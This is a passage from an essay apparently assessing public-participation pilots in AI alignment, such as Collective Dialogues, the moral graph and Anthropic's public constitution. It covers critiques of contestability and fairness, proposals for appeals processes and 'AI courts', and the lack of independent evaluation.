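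Lazar and Manuali assess the use of language models in democratic processes against six values. Three matter for their own sake: equality, participation, and authorisation, which includes people's control over those who act on their behalf. The other three are practical benefits. Conciliation helps people with competing interests live together, transformation lets people change their views by engaging with one another, and collective intelligence leads to better decisions.

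Lazar and Manuali see a particular problem with using language models for conciliation, the reconciling of competing interests. When a model picks the winning statement by predicting which will have the broadest appeal, people on the losing side can't inspect its reasoning, and a second run might produce a different winner. After a majority vote, they could ask for a recount. Lazar and Manuali conclude that conciliation procedures need to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models can't currently meet these criteria.

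Lazar and Manuali also doubt that participants' later approval of a model's output proves much, partly because vague statements can win approval. Like jurors, the participants calmly discussed problems that mostly didn't concern them directly, and Lazar and Manuali suspect any democratic method would look attractive under those conditions.

These criticisms apply more to the moral graph, where participants judged GPT-4's stories and nobody voted on the graph as a whole, than to Collective Dialogues, where the public voted on the finished policies. Both teams could have repeated GPT-4's steps ten times with the same input and counted how often the same clauses or pairs of values appeared. If most changed between runs, the result would depend heavily on chance.

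Being able to challenge a result may matter even to people who never do so. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not see the algorithm as fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. They may have valued having a say, or they may have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was the best available.

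Collective Dialogues let participants object to a draft, but none of the three main pilots offered a way to appeal the final version. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes public bodies called "AI courts", which would decide how a constitution applies to specific cases and collect their rulings to train new models. For example, a user annoyed that the Public model wouldn't write a scary story could ask such a court whether the principle about scary responses covers fiction.

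*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the legal system, in which the public can comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. It counts the Anthropic pilot as one of the few cases of meaningful public participation in alignment. But the pilot was a single exercise, whereas courts and regulators keep hearing from the public after a law has passed.

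Besides stating what they want, people can contribute by finding gaps in rules. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that helps the public examine the rules governing AI, and its participants identified places where those rules were not specific enough. The system is limited as a tool for challenging rules because its average recall, the share of relevant material it found, fell from 99.1% with a fixed set of documents to 83.0% when it had to find the documents first.

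A developer with an appeals process could publish how many challenges it received, how many got a reasoned answer and how many led to a change. The number of challenges would need careful interpretation, because people who don't challenge a rule might be satisfied with it or might not know they can object.

### Evaluation by outsiders

Nearly all the figures used to judge the three main pilots came from their designers or sponsors. The teams published a great deal, including votes and code, so outsiders can repeat many of the calculations. But outsiders can't learn how participants in 2023 would have answered a question that the designers left out.

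In an independent evaluation, an outside team would write the survey, fix its method of analysis before seeing the answers and publish the results whatever they were. Ovadya and colleagues' Democratic System Card is a possible starting point. It lists questions for assessing a process on each of their 13 dimensions, including to what extent outsiders can verify how the process was carried out and whether any organisation is powerful enough to hold the developer to its promises.

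The framework is also connected to the pilots, since Ovadya and Konya from Collective Dialogues and Flynn Devine from Recursive Public are among its authors. Stanford's forums are not fully independent either, because the lab's director, James Fishkin, developed deliberative polling, the method it uses. Control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from that of outside events, but they don't prevent designers from choosing questions on which their method is likely to do well.

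### What a three-month pilot could have measured

The teams have a good answer to some of these criticisms. OpenAI planned to notify the winning applicants by 14 July 2023, which left 14 weeks until their reports were due. Konya and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that every aspect of every step is open to criticism. They list eight limitations, including the facilitators' influence, and point out that many decision-making processes in regular use have far more. For instance, the existing alternative to Anthropic's public constitution was one written by the company's staff.

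The grant teams also couldn't measure how participants used a power that OpenAI hadn't given them. At most, the teams could have asked OpenAI to state in advance what it would do with a popular policy. Anthropic helped run its own pilot and controlled the model, so it could have announced beforehand the criteria a principle had to meet to enter Claude's constitution.

The low stakes are a further defence. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's coercive power than for a chatbot's conversational norms, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. An experiment with non-binding results also has little need for an appeals process. This defence weakens if a company cites such an experiment to justify the rules of a widely used product.

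Some of the omissions are harder to excuse because the measurements would have been cheap. Each run in Collective Dialogues cost about $10,000. A ten-minute survey of 300 participants a month later would have shown whether their opinions had lasted. At the team's top rate of $15 an hour, it would have cost about $750 plus the panel's fees. Adding a few factual questions would have cost even less.
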